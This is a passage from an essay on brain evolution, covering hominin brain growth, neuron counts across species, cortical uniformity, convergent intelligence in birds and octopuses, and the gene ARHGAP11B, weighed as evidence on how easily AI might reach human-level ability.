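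A newer study by Hubbe and Harvati (2026), *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, casts doubt on steady selection of any strength. They measured the shape and size of the outside of 57 fossil braincases and compared six models of how they changed. Random walks and stasis fitted best, and gradual selection in one direction had little support. But with only five or six groups of fossils in each lineage, their method favours simple models, and for Neanderthals the best model changed when they removed or merged groups. Their random-walk model also allows steps of whatever size fits the skulls. Roseman and Auerbach limited the steps to what drift could plausibly produce, so their study is the better test of whether drift was enough to explain the changes.

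Long-lasting trends of this kind are rare among fossils. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements in which a consistent direction of change best described only 5%, or 13% with more sensitive methods. In most of the others, size or shape either stayed much the same or fluctuated with no consistent direction. The growth of hominin brains therefore stands out for how long it lasted, even though the change per generation was tiny.

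### What may have set the pace

If selection could have enlarged brains much faster, something must have limited their growth or given larger brains only a small net advantage. Energy is the obvious candidate. Mahon reports that the brain takes about 20% of an adult's resting energy use, 50 to 55% of a newborn's and over 65% of a four- or five-year-old's. The burden of a larger brain is therefore greatest in the years when other people have to supply the child's food. Meat, marrow and later cooking may have allowed mothers to put more energy into their children's brains, and a smaller gut may also have freed some energy.

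Better food alone was probably not enough to make hominin brains grow. Tattersall and colleagues point out that hominins were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, which gave them access to meat, yet the brains of *Australopithecus* did not grow in response. By Gingerich's dates, growth began about 800,000 years later.

Birth also limits brain growth, because walking upright restricts the width of the pelvis and the head has to pass through it. Human brains are about 28% of their adult size at birth, against roughly 40% in chimpanzees and 70% in macaques. Human brains then reach half their adult size by the end of the first year. Our ancestors got around the limit by having more of the brain's growth happen after birth, which meant feeding a fast-growing brain outside the womb.

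Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew when limits like these relaxed, for example as hunting and cooking improved the food supply. This would explain long static periods without assuming that evolution had run into a hard problem of brain design.

Selection may not have acted on brain size directly. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, modeled brain growth mathematically, assuming that the genes that enlarge the brain also affect how many mature egg follicles women have later in life. In the model, selection for fertility enlarges the brain as a side effect, provided that life is hard and people can learn skills from one another. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compared it with the fossils and found a fairly good match, except that the model's brains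 never become as large as those of the late Ice Age and begin to shrink about 180,000 years ago, much too early. The match shows that an indirect cause is possible, but other causes could produce the same curve.

These drawbacks weaken both simple inferences from the dates. Three million years was more than enough time for brain size, at least, to change, so people who think the human step was easy can't infer from the short period that little changed. Size is also unusually easy to select for, because every population already contains people with larger and smaller brains. A new kind of circuit might require the right mutation, and the rate at which skulls grew doesn't show how long that mutation would take to appear.

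The slow pace isn't good evidence that the step was hard either, since average brain size can stay the same for 800,000 years because mothers cannot feed children with larger brains. An AI developer who wants a larger network has to pay for chips and electricity, but doesn't face the limits that birth and childhood survival place on brain size. If the human advantage came mostly from having more of the same tissue, which endocranial volumes alone can't establish, developers can learn very little from these biological delays about how long their own work will take.

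## Neuron counts and cortical structure in living species

Fossil skulls show the volume of a brain, but two brains of the same volume can contain very different numbers of neurons. In living species, researchers can count the neurons and test whether the human brain is mostly a larger version of an ape's. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, argued that it is in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), because our 86 billion neurons, and the energy they use, are what one would expect of a primate brain this large.

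Some AI researchers combine this with an older idea, that the neocortex consists of one circuit repeated many times. Together they suggest that an engineer needs only that circuit's learning procedure and enough hardware to run many copies of the circuit.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

The older way to count neurons is stereology. A researcher slices the brain, counts the cells inside small frames placed at random on some of the slices, and scales the count up to the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel writes in Scientific American that this is accurate when done carefully but far too slow for whole large brains. In the 1970s, other researchers had suggested extracting all the DNA from a brain and dividing the total by the amount in one cell. She decided instead to extract and count the nuclei, which hold the DNA.

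Her group cuts a preserved brain into blocks and grinds each block in detergent, which breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei intact. Stirring spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid. The researchers add a dye that makes DNA glow, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. They then add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. If a block yields 100 million nuclei and 30% of them carry the antibody, it contained about 30 million neurons. *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue* notes that the method assumes one nucleus per cell. According to *All brains are made of this*, the method gives results similar to those of stereology.

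Theestimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) points out that it comes from the brains of four men, which is enough to place the average only between about 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. The method also uses an antibody to detect the protein NeuN, which some types of neuron lack, so it can miss them. Among the five women, a brain of 1,014 grams had 72 billion neurons and one of 1,403 grams had 63 billion.

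Estimates for the human cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual counts from about 7 to 32 billion.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of the cortical counts in the table below. The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), and the pilot whale figure comes from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014). The totals marked "calculated" come from applying a formula for primates to brain mass.

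| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 86 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | about 28 (calculated) | 6–7 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | about 7 (calculated) | 1.7 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 57 | 3.2 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | – | 37.2 (by stereology) |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but has about a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the huge cerebellum may serve the trunk, or communication by very low sounds.

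The group had earlier proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure elephants should be far more capable than people, so this count led the group to attribute cognitive ability to the number of neurons in the cortex alone. That may be correct, but the elephant count isn't an independent test of a hypothesis that it helped to shape.

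### Scaling in primates and rodents

To compare species, the group fits an equation of this form:

brain mass = *c* × (number of neurons)<sup>*a*</sup>

If *a* is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass. If *a* is greater than 1, mass rises faster than the number of neurons because the neurons get larger. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report an *a* of 1.13 for the whole brain in primates and 1.29 in a pooled group of other mammals that includes rodents. For the cortex, the values are 1.09 and 1.58. A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy (10<sup>1.09</sup>), compared with about 38 times for a non-primate cortex (10<sup>1.58</sup>).

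Herculano-Houzel's group once calculated that a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms, in a body of 109 tons. Under the scaling rule for primates, a brain with that many neurons would weigh 1.45 kilograms, in a body of 73 kilograms. The 45-kilogram estimate extends the rodent trend far beyond the size of any real rodent, and the newer equation for all non-primates gives less than 10 kilograms. The difference is still large for the cortex alone, since a cortex with 16 billion neurons would weigh around 20 kilograms under the non-primate rule but weighs little more than one kilogram in humans.

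Humans fit the primate pattern fairly well. The primate equation predicts about 78 billion neurons for a 1,460-gram brain, well inside Goriely's range for men. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the brainstem and other deep regions is also typical of primates. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, the prefrontal region, which supports planning and abstract thought, has the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates. Mahon likewise reports that the human frontal lobe is about as large as expected for a great ape with a brain our size.

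The fit is looser for the cortex. The group's formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons from the mass of a human brain, and the measured average is a third lower. Chimpanzees and macaques also have fewer than predicted, by smaller margins. So the human cortex shows no sign of extra neurons for its size, but the fit is too loose to say it has exactly the number expected of a scaled-up primate. The human brain is also far heavier than any other in the primate data, so it strongly influences the fitted line.

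### The dispute over whales

Whales are the most serious challenge to the idea that human ability comes from having the most cortical neurons. Mortensen and colleagues used stereology to estimate the number of neurons in the neocortex of ten long-finned pilot whales, a large species of dolphin, killed in a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Their estimate was 37.2 billion, almost twice the human figure from the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why humans outperform whales.

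*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) proposed instead that whale brains follow the same scaling rule as those of their even-toed hoofed relatives, such as pigs and giraffes. By that rule, a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the proposal on a minke whale, a species for which an earlier stereological study had reported 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They divided the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks, dissolved them all to count the neurons, and doubled the result. The total was 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule predicts for a cortex of that mass and far below the 35.9 billion that the primate rule predicts. This is good evidence for the non-primate rule because the group had made that prediction years earlier.

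Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the higher estimates on poor sampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per frame, and Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 per animal. But a small random sample mostly adds random error, which should be roughly 7% for a count of 200 neurons. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were above 29 billion neurons. Overestimating the number about tenfold in every animal would require a consistent mistake, such as misidentifying cells or mismeasuring the volume they came from.

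The dissolving method could also have a consistent error if NeuN labels whale tissue poorly. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that their count of non-neuronal cells roughly matches the earlier one. This is a weak check, because if the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, the whole gap between the two minke estimates, those neurons would have made up only about 7% of the 133 billion cells classed as non-neuronal. The agreement with hoofed mammals is more convincing. The lower count is probably closer to the truth, but it rests on one animal, and dissolving a pilot whale brain would answer Mortensen and colleagues much more directly.

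If the high count is right, differences in cortical structure could still explain why pilot whales don't have human abilities. Their cortical neurons are less densely packed, so signals have to travel farther between them. Whale neurons may also have fewer connections. Minke whale neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) and fewer of the spines on which most excitatory synapses form than the neurons of giraffes, which have much smaller brains. Layer IV of the cortex, a major entry point for sensory signals in most mammals, is absent or very poorly developed in whales. But these explanations imply that wiring matters as well as the number of neurons, so anyone who accepts them can't treat the number as a sufficient explanation of human abilities.

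Whales have no hands, so they could not make tools or keep written records however well they could think. Their lack of technology is therefore poor evidence about their intelligence. This argument works less well for elephants, which can handle objects with their trunks, but elephants have relatively few cortical neurons anyway. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues say there is no solid behavioural evidence that whales match even the great apes.

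### One circuit, many copies

The second claim concerns what the neurons do. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pushed electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that processes touch. According to Mahon, cells along one track responded to touch on the surface of the skin, while those along another responded to deeper pressure. Mountcastle inferred that the cortex consists of vertical columns about half a millimetre wide. In 1978 he proposed that every part of the neocortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex has much the same circuitry as the auditory cortex, and it handles sight because it receives signals from the eyes.

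The way the cortex grew gives this some support. From shrews to the largest whales, its surface area increases about 10,000-fold, while its average thickness stays between 0.4 and 2.8 millimetres. The cortex seems to have expanded mainly by adding units side by side. Experiments on newborn ferrets provide better evidence about function. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

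Jeff Hawkins, who founded the computer company Palm before turning to brain research, built his theory of intelligence on Mountcastle's proposal. He argues that each column learns models of things in the world by predicting what it will sense next. He thinks engineers could build this procedure into machines without copying the older parts of the brain that produce hunger or fear. In a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell described the brain as a universal learning machine whose abilities come mostly from general learning at large scale. He expected artificial networks to gain similar abilities as they approached the brain's computing power.

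The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more qualified version of the argument. He thinks the neocortex is roughly uniform, and that corresponding tissue in birds and lizards may do a similar calculation with its cells arranged differently. But he doesn't think identical columns would be enough without suitable connections between regions from the start and older parts of the brain to direct their learning, for example by marking human speech as worth attention.

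Byrnes also answers the objection that real neurons are too complicated to understand. Neuroscientists have struggled for decades to explain how a small cluster of neurons drives the movements of a crab's stomach. Yet the cluster produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can write in one line of code. He argues that engineers can likewise reproduce what the cortex computes without reproducing its chemistry.

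This is a good reason not to infer difficulty from biological detail, but it doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem. A rhythm is easy to program because everyone knows what a rhythm is, whereas nobody has described what a cortical column computes as completely. We also can't infer how complicated a column is from the number of copies.

### Differences between regions and species

The cortex is not strictly uniform. If it consisted of identical columns, every square millimetre of its surface would cover about the same number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give averages of 10,752 in the elephant, 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in the squirrel monkey. The cortex also varies within a single brain. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* compared 18 areas in mice and found zones that differed quantitatively.

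Cortical columns vary between species. Many Old World monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye in the visual cortex. In most New World monkeys these columns are rudimentary, yet the animals see about equally well. Mahon notes that such cases have led some researchers to doubt that columns have any essential function.

None of this disproves a common learning procedure, because columns of different sizes might do the same calculation, just as two computers can run the same program with different amounts of memory. Variation in the neurons' shapes and connections is harder to reconcile with one. In primates, neurons in the upper layers of the frontal cortex have larger and more branched dendrites than those in the areas that first receive sensory signals. In frontal and temporal areas, the total dendrite length of such a neuron is about 1.5 times as great in macaques as in mice,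 and 3 times as great in humans. Mahon reports no such difference between species in the primary visual cortex. A neuron with more branches can combine more inputs, so parts of the human cortex may be able to do things that a mouse's cortex could not do at any size.

The regions are also partly set up before learning begins. Small-brained mammals have about 10 to 15 cortical areas, and humans may have close to 200. Researchers have debated whether incoming signals create these areas or whether genes mark them out in the embryo. Mahon says opinion is moving towards the genetic explanation, with experience refining the map later. If that is right, an engineer who had the learning procedure would still have to work out how to connect the copies.

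Some researchers believe that the human brain was reorganised as it grew larger during evolution. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway maintained in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005) that this reorganisation mattered at least as much as the growth. The article gives the example of large spindle-shaped neurons in areas involved in uncertain decisions. These neurons were then known only in apes and humans, and were much more numerous in humans. Researchers have since reported similar cells in whales and elephants, and the function of these cells remains unclear.

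Researchers can now look for new cell types systematically by comparing single cells. Mahon cites two types of neuron in the third layer of the human cortex that appear to be missing in mice. In 2023 Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in cells from one part of the temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two species of monkey. Humans and the other great apes had nearly the same set of cell types in similar layers. But gene activity in neurons had changed faster on the human line than on the chimpanzee line, and some of the affected genes help to build or operate synapses. The results make a major new component in that region unlikely, but they can't rule out important changes in how familiar cells connect, because gene activity doesn't show which cells are connected.

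*Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) describes a similar balance across mammals. Nearly all the structures and cell types of a mouse brain also occur in primates, yet species differ enough to complicate medical research that relies on mice.

### Is the human brain more of the same?

There is good evidence that the human brain is made of the same things as other primate brains, in larger numbers. Its cells are overwhelmingly of types that apes also have, and their numbers are close to those expected for a large primate. In part of the temporal cortex, humans have about 4,850 synapses per neuron, compared with 3,550 in gorillas, 2,885 in chimpanzees and 2,160 in macaques, but this apparent human specialty may be a consequence of brain size. The number of synapses in a given volume of cortex differs by less than a factor of two across 25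 primate species whose brain weights differ 500-fold. As brains grow and neurons spread out, each neuron therefore gets more synapses without any new rule for making them.

Neuron count is a plausible explanation of human ability, but not an established one. Humans have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and, in one temporal region, 1.7 times as many synapses per neuron. If that region is typical, the human cortex has roughly four times as many connections. That increase may have been enough to produce language and mathematics, perhaps with help from what people learn from one another, or changes in wiring may also have mattered a great deal. We can't tell which from cell counts. Gorillas have about 9 billion cortical neurons and chimpanzees have 6 or 7 billion, yet gorillas aren't obviously more intelligent, which is a reason to doubt that ability rises smoothly with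 neuron count.

The strictest version, which holds that the cortex consists of identical units and that only their number matters, is false. Byrnes's version could still be true because it allows for differences between regions and for guidance from the rest of the brain. If he is right, engineers can ignore much of the brain's biological detail, but finding the learning procedure and scaling it up would not be enough. They would also need a workable arrangement of its copies and some substitute for the signals that direct it.

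## Complex brains that evolved independently

Birds have no neocortex, and octopuses have no pallium, but some species in both groups solve problems that people once thought only mammals could solve. If these abilities evolved separately from ours, they are better evidence of how easily evolution produces intelligence than our existence is.

The observation selection effect that weakens the evidence from our own existence does not apply to crows and octopuses, because people could have evolved on a planet without clever birds or molluscs. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with echolocation, which our evolution did not require either. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, so its probability rises from 50% to about 99%. The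 same calculation for human-level intelligence would leave the probability at 50%, because every planet with such observers has it. Both calculations treat Earth as a random pick from the planets with such observers, which some philosophers dispute.

### Crows and octopuses

In the best-known experiment on crows, researchers put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave a straight wire to Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. Without training, she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. Shulman and Bostrom cite this along with evidence that wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on patterns of tool use and deceive other birds to protect hidden food. In 2016, however, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows often bend twigs when they make tools. So Betty may have been applying a habit of her species to a new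 material, which is still impressive but less inventive than it first looked. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) also mentions planning in ravens and counting in crows.

Corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, have small brains with very densely packed neurons. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues applied Herculano-Houzel's dissolving method to 28 bird species. A raven's pallium contained about 1.2 billion neurons, in a brain of about 14 grams. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion in its cortex, but its brain weighs over six times as much. Chimpanzees have at least five times as many cortical neurons as a raven has in its whole pallium. If corvids match apes on some tasks, as several researchers claim, either those tasks need far fewer neurons than an ape has or the corvid brain uses its neurons more efficiently.

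In a well-known experiment published in 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, and let untrained octopuses watch from a neighbouring tank. When tested alone, the observers mostly attacked the colour they had seen the trained octopuses choose, and they learned this faster than the trained octopuses had. The experiment shows flexible learning in an animal with about half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms. It does not prove imitation, because watching may simply have drawn the observers' attention to one ball.

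The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, it was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Nearly everything that makes an octopus clever must have evolved after that. Our last common ancestor with crows lived a little over 300 million years ago and already had a complete vertebrate brain. Elephants, which Shulman and Bostrom also count as impressively intelligent, separated from our line only about 100 million years ago and have a neocortex like ours. Of the three, the octopus therefore evolved its intelligence most independently of us. Crows are more capable in many ways, but how much they add to the argument depends on how much of their brain they inherited from the ancestor they share with us.

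### Similar circuits, built differently

In the neocortex, signals from the senses pass through three kinds of excitatory neuron, which make other neurons more likely to fire. Input neurons receive the signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the forebrain, and pass them to integrator neurons. These connect to output neurons, which send the result to other parts of the brain. Birds have circuits with the same three stages, but the cells form clusters instead of six layers. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Are Far More Humanlike Than Once Thought* reported on two papers that found the bird pallium much more like the neocortex than biologists had assumed. Some researchers think the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had this circuit and both lineages kept it, while others think each lineage evolved its own.

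Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 favour separate evolution. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. They reasoned that if two species inherited a circuit from a common ancestor, its neurons should still form in the same part of the embryo and in the same order.

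To find the order, the team injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that form around the time of the injection keep the label, so researchers can later see where they ended up. In mice, output neurons form before input neurons, and integrators form last. Chicks have two candidate circuits, and neither follows this order:

- The dorsal ventricular ridge is a large mass of cells that makes up most of the bird pallium. Its input neurons form first. It grows from the lower part of the embryonic pallium, which in mammals produces mainly smell cortex and part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions.
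- The hyperpallium lies above it and grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex. Its neurons form mostly in the middle and late stages, and the time at which one forms does not predict its role in the circuit.

The geckos complicate the case for separate evolution. Their lower circuit developed in the same order as the chick's ridge, but in their upper circuit the output neurons formed first, as in mice. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues chose geckos partly because their pallium is probably closer to the ancestral form than a bird's is. If so, mammals and lizards may have inherited the output-first order in the upper circuit from their common ancestor, and birds may have lost it. The team had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage, too few for a statistical test, so this comparison needs repeating.

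The team also measured gene activity in early-forming neurons, about 3,100 from chicks and 3,600 from mice. They pooled equal numbers from each species and used a program to group the cells by similarity. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, formed four groups, each with many cells from both species. Excitatory neurons formed six groups, four of which consisted almost entirely of cells from one species. The only excitatory types that closely matched across species were some deep cortical neurons in mice and cells in the chick's mesopallium, a region between the two bird circuits.

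Finally, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated the growth of both circuits by adding neurons to a randomly connected network at the rates they had measured. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity, which they take as a sign that similar functional demands shaped both circuits. I think the simulation is the weakest part of the study, because a randomly connected network can't show that the adult circuits process information in the same way.

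### How much birds and mammals inherited

The conclusion depends on the assumption that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues support this assumption with the cerebellum, whose circuit forms in the same order in all the amniotes they had tested. They add that nobody has found a three-stage circuit of this kind in amphibians, and that later research failed to confirm reports of one in fish. But they acknowledge that their method can't rule out inheritance. Evolution might have preserved a useful circuit while changing how embryos build it. This is easier to believe because they also found that most neurons in the chick's hearing circuit form late, while the input neurons of the visual circuit in the same ridge form early. Timing that differs this much within one structure in one bird may be an unreliable guide to ancestry.

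The other *Science* study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), first appeared as a preprint. It measured gene activity in nearly 92,000 cells from the pallium of adult chickens, compared them with cells from lizards and mice, and followed more than 142,000 cells through eight stages of embryonic development. Birds shared most of their inhibitory neuron types, and several excitatory types in the hippocampus, with other amniotes. Elsewhere in the pallium, the excitatory neurons had diverged. The input neurons in the chicken's ridge, which some researchers had equated with the input layer of the neocortex, looked more like neurons in the smell cortex of mice.

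Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within the chicken brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which is the largest part of the ridge, grow from separate embryonic regions. Their cells remain mostly different until shortly before hatching, but in adults many of their neurons are nearly indistinguishable. The team also compared matching cell types from the two regions and found no significant differences in which stretches of DNA were accessible, though this test relied on a single bird. Evidently, neurons with different origins can end up with very similar gene activity, perhaps because they do similar jobs.

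This makes the dispute harder to settle in either direction. A resemblance between a bird neuron and a mouse neuron does not prove that both species inherited that type of neuron if neurons can become alike without a common origin. But if embryonic origin does not determine what an adult neuron is like, a difference in origin is weaker evidence that the neurons are unrelated. Some researchers regard cells with equivalent gene activity as the same inherited type wherever they form, while Rueda-Alaña and colleagues would call them convergent.

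Outside the hippocampus, the excitatory neurons of the mesopallium are the strongest candidate for an inherited excitatory cell type. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on in particular cells. They trained neural networks to recognise the enhancer patterns of each cell type in one species and looked for the same patterns in others. Inhibitory neurons again matched closely. Excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees, and those of the mesopallium were most similar to neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Shared enhancer patterns support common ancestry because they involve the instructions for making a cell type as well as the genes it uses, but they don't prove it, since selection can also produce similar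 instructions twice. Zaremba and colleagues' preprint described the mesopallial resemblance as homology, meaning descent from the same ancestral cells, but the version published in 2025 describes the gene activity only as "akin".

Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, perhaps more so than intended. Although birds and bats evolved wings separately, both did so from front legs inherited from a common ancestor. Likewise, birds and mammals probably evolved much of their sensory circuitry separately, using inhibitory neurons, embryonic stem cells and a general layout of the pallium that they already shared.

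None of these studies examined crows. Chickens are not known for their intelligence, so the studies show how bird brains in general differ from ours, not what makes some birds intelligent. Even if birds and mammals inherited the three-stage circuit from a common ancestor, the intelligence of crows almost certainly evolved later, because most other descendants of that ancestor, including lizards and turtles, show little sign of it. But part of the basis for intelligence in both crows and apes would then have evolved only once, more than 300 million years ago.

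### What convergence rules out

Shulman and Bostrom treat the difficulty of evolving human intelligence as a sum of the particular ways it could have been hard, so each one that the evidence rules out lowers the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 40% chance that human intelligence was extraordinarily hard to evolve. That includes a 15% chance that the obstacle lay between simple nervous systems and crow-like abilities, and a 25% chance that it lay somewhere else. If evidence from crows and octopuses rules out the first possibility, the chance falls to 25 out of 85, or about 29%, so most of the worry remains.

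*What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides by Shulman, describes three possibilities consistent with the intelligence of crows and octopuses. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a very improbable step between animals like these and humans. Or the common ancestor of these animals and humans may, by luck, have had a type of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

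Shulman and Bostrom also warn that similar behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods do not adapt easily to other tasks. A crow's brain might likewise use methods that work well for a crow but could never be extended to human level. AI developers would then learn little from how easily those methods evolved. The bird studies provide only indirect evidence on this question. Similar circuits make it more plausible that crows and mammals process information in similar ways, but differences between their excitatory neurons make it less plausible. Crows and octopuses may also have not reached human abilities for reasons unrelated to their brains' methods. A flying bird can't carry a heavy brain, and most octopuses die within a year or two, which leaves them little time to benefit from learning.

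Luck in the common ancestor is harder to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of early neurons might similarly have been essential to later intelligence and extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. They say nervous systems evolved only once, although some zoologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately. An unlikely step that old would probably matter less to AI than a recent one. Shulman points out that engineers already have computers and can dissect simple nervous systems, and models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, though they might still leave out something important.

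No second lineage reached human level, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence. If the step from a crow or an elephant to a human were easy, one might expect several species to have taken it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to reach human level may usually prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many animals to extinction, apparently including all other hominins, and now fill the role of dominant tool user. Neanderthals came closest to being a second example, but they would not have been an independent one because they shared a large-brained ancestor with us.

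This reply also applies to the time before humans. If descendants of some other animal had reached human level 50 million years ago, they would probably be the ones asking the question, and we would not exist. Almost any species that asks it will therefore be the first on its planet to reach human level, whether the last step is easy or hard. This means that our being first is not a reason to think the step was hard, though the reply doesn't show that it was easy.

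## Genes behind the enlarged human cortex

The human cortex has about 2.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Nearly all cortical neurons form before birth, so the difference comes mainly from how often cells divide in the embryo. Researchers have found several human genes and stretches of DNA that increase these divisions in other animals. If a few such changes produced the human cortex, evolution enlarged it with very little new genetic information. That would be a biological precedent for expecting AI to reach human level mainly through scale, provided that the larger cortex is also what made human thought possible.

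### How extra divisions multiply neurons

Neurons, which do not divide, descend from progenitor cells that at first line the fluid-filled cavities of the embryonic brain. Each early progenitor divides into two more progenitors. *What Makes Organoids Good Models of Human Neurogenesis?* notes that the number of these early progenitors and their early divisions already set the difference in size between mouse and human cortices.

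Suppose an embryo starts with 1,000 founder cells. After ten rounds of division it has 1,000 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024,000, and after eleven it has 2,048,000. If later development stays the same, the eleventh round doubles the number of neurons in the finished cortex. Multiplying the number of neurons by 2.5 takes about 1.3 extra rounds (log<sub>2</sub> 2.5).

The founders then turn into radial glia. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that a radial glial cell usually divides into one copy of itself and one more specialised cell, typically a basal progenitor, which can divide again farther from the cavity. If a radial glial cell divides ten times and each specialised daughter goes through *k* rounds of doubling before becoming neurons, the total is 10 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> neurons, or 20 after one round and 80 after three. *Examining the NEUROG2 lineage and associated gene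 expression in human cortical organoids* reports that basal progenitors divide several times in species with folded brains and produce many more neurons than in rodents. Some radial glia also leave the cavity's edge and keep renewing themselves. Biologists call these basal radial glia and think they were especially important in the growth of the primate cortex.

The cortex forms from the inside out, so late divisions mostly add neurons to its upper layers. Real development is less regular than this arithmetic because cells die and divide at different speeds. Even so, a mutation can add neurons just by keeping progenitors dividing a little longer, without specifying each new neuron.

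### ARHGAP11B

The best-studied candidate is ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. It arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, ARHGAP11A. *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models* (Heide and Huttner, 2020) describes how a single letter in the copy then changed from C to G. As a result, cells cut 55 letters out of the gene's RNA and read the rest differently, which gives the protein a new ending of 47 amino acids. The protein's effect on progenitors depends on this ending.

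Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues tested ARHGAP11B in ferrets, which already have a folded cortex and many basal radial glia (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, 2018). They injected DNA carrying the gene into the brains of embryos on day 33 of pregnancy and used electric pulses to move it into the progenitors. Control embryos received DNA without the gene. A week later, the treated cortex contained three times as many dividing basal progenitors as the controls, and five times as many in the outermost zone.

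It also kept making neurons for longer. When the team labelled dividing cells five days after birth, a fifth of the labelled cells descended from treated progenitors had become neurons by day 16, compared with none in the controls. Among treated cells, the number of upper-layer neurons rose 3.3-fold or 5.6-fold, depending on the marker used to identify them.

The effect on the whole brain was much smaller. The upper layers were 24% thicker and the top of the cortex about 10% longer from side to side, but brain mass and folding did not change significantly. Many of the extra neurons were packed in more densely. The experiment covered only a few animals and switched the gene on far more strongly than is natural.

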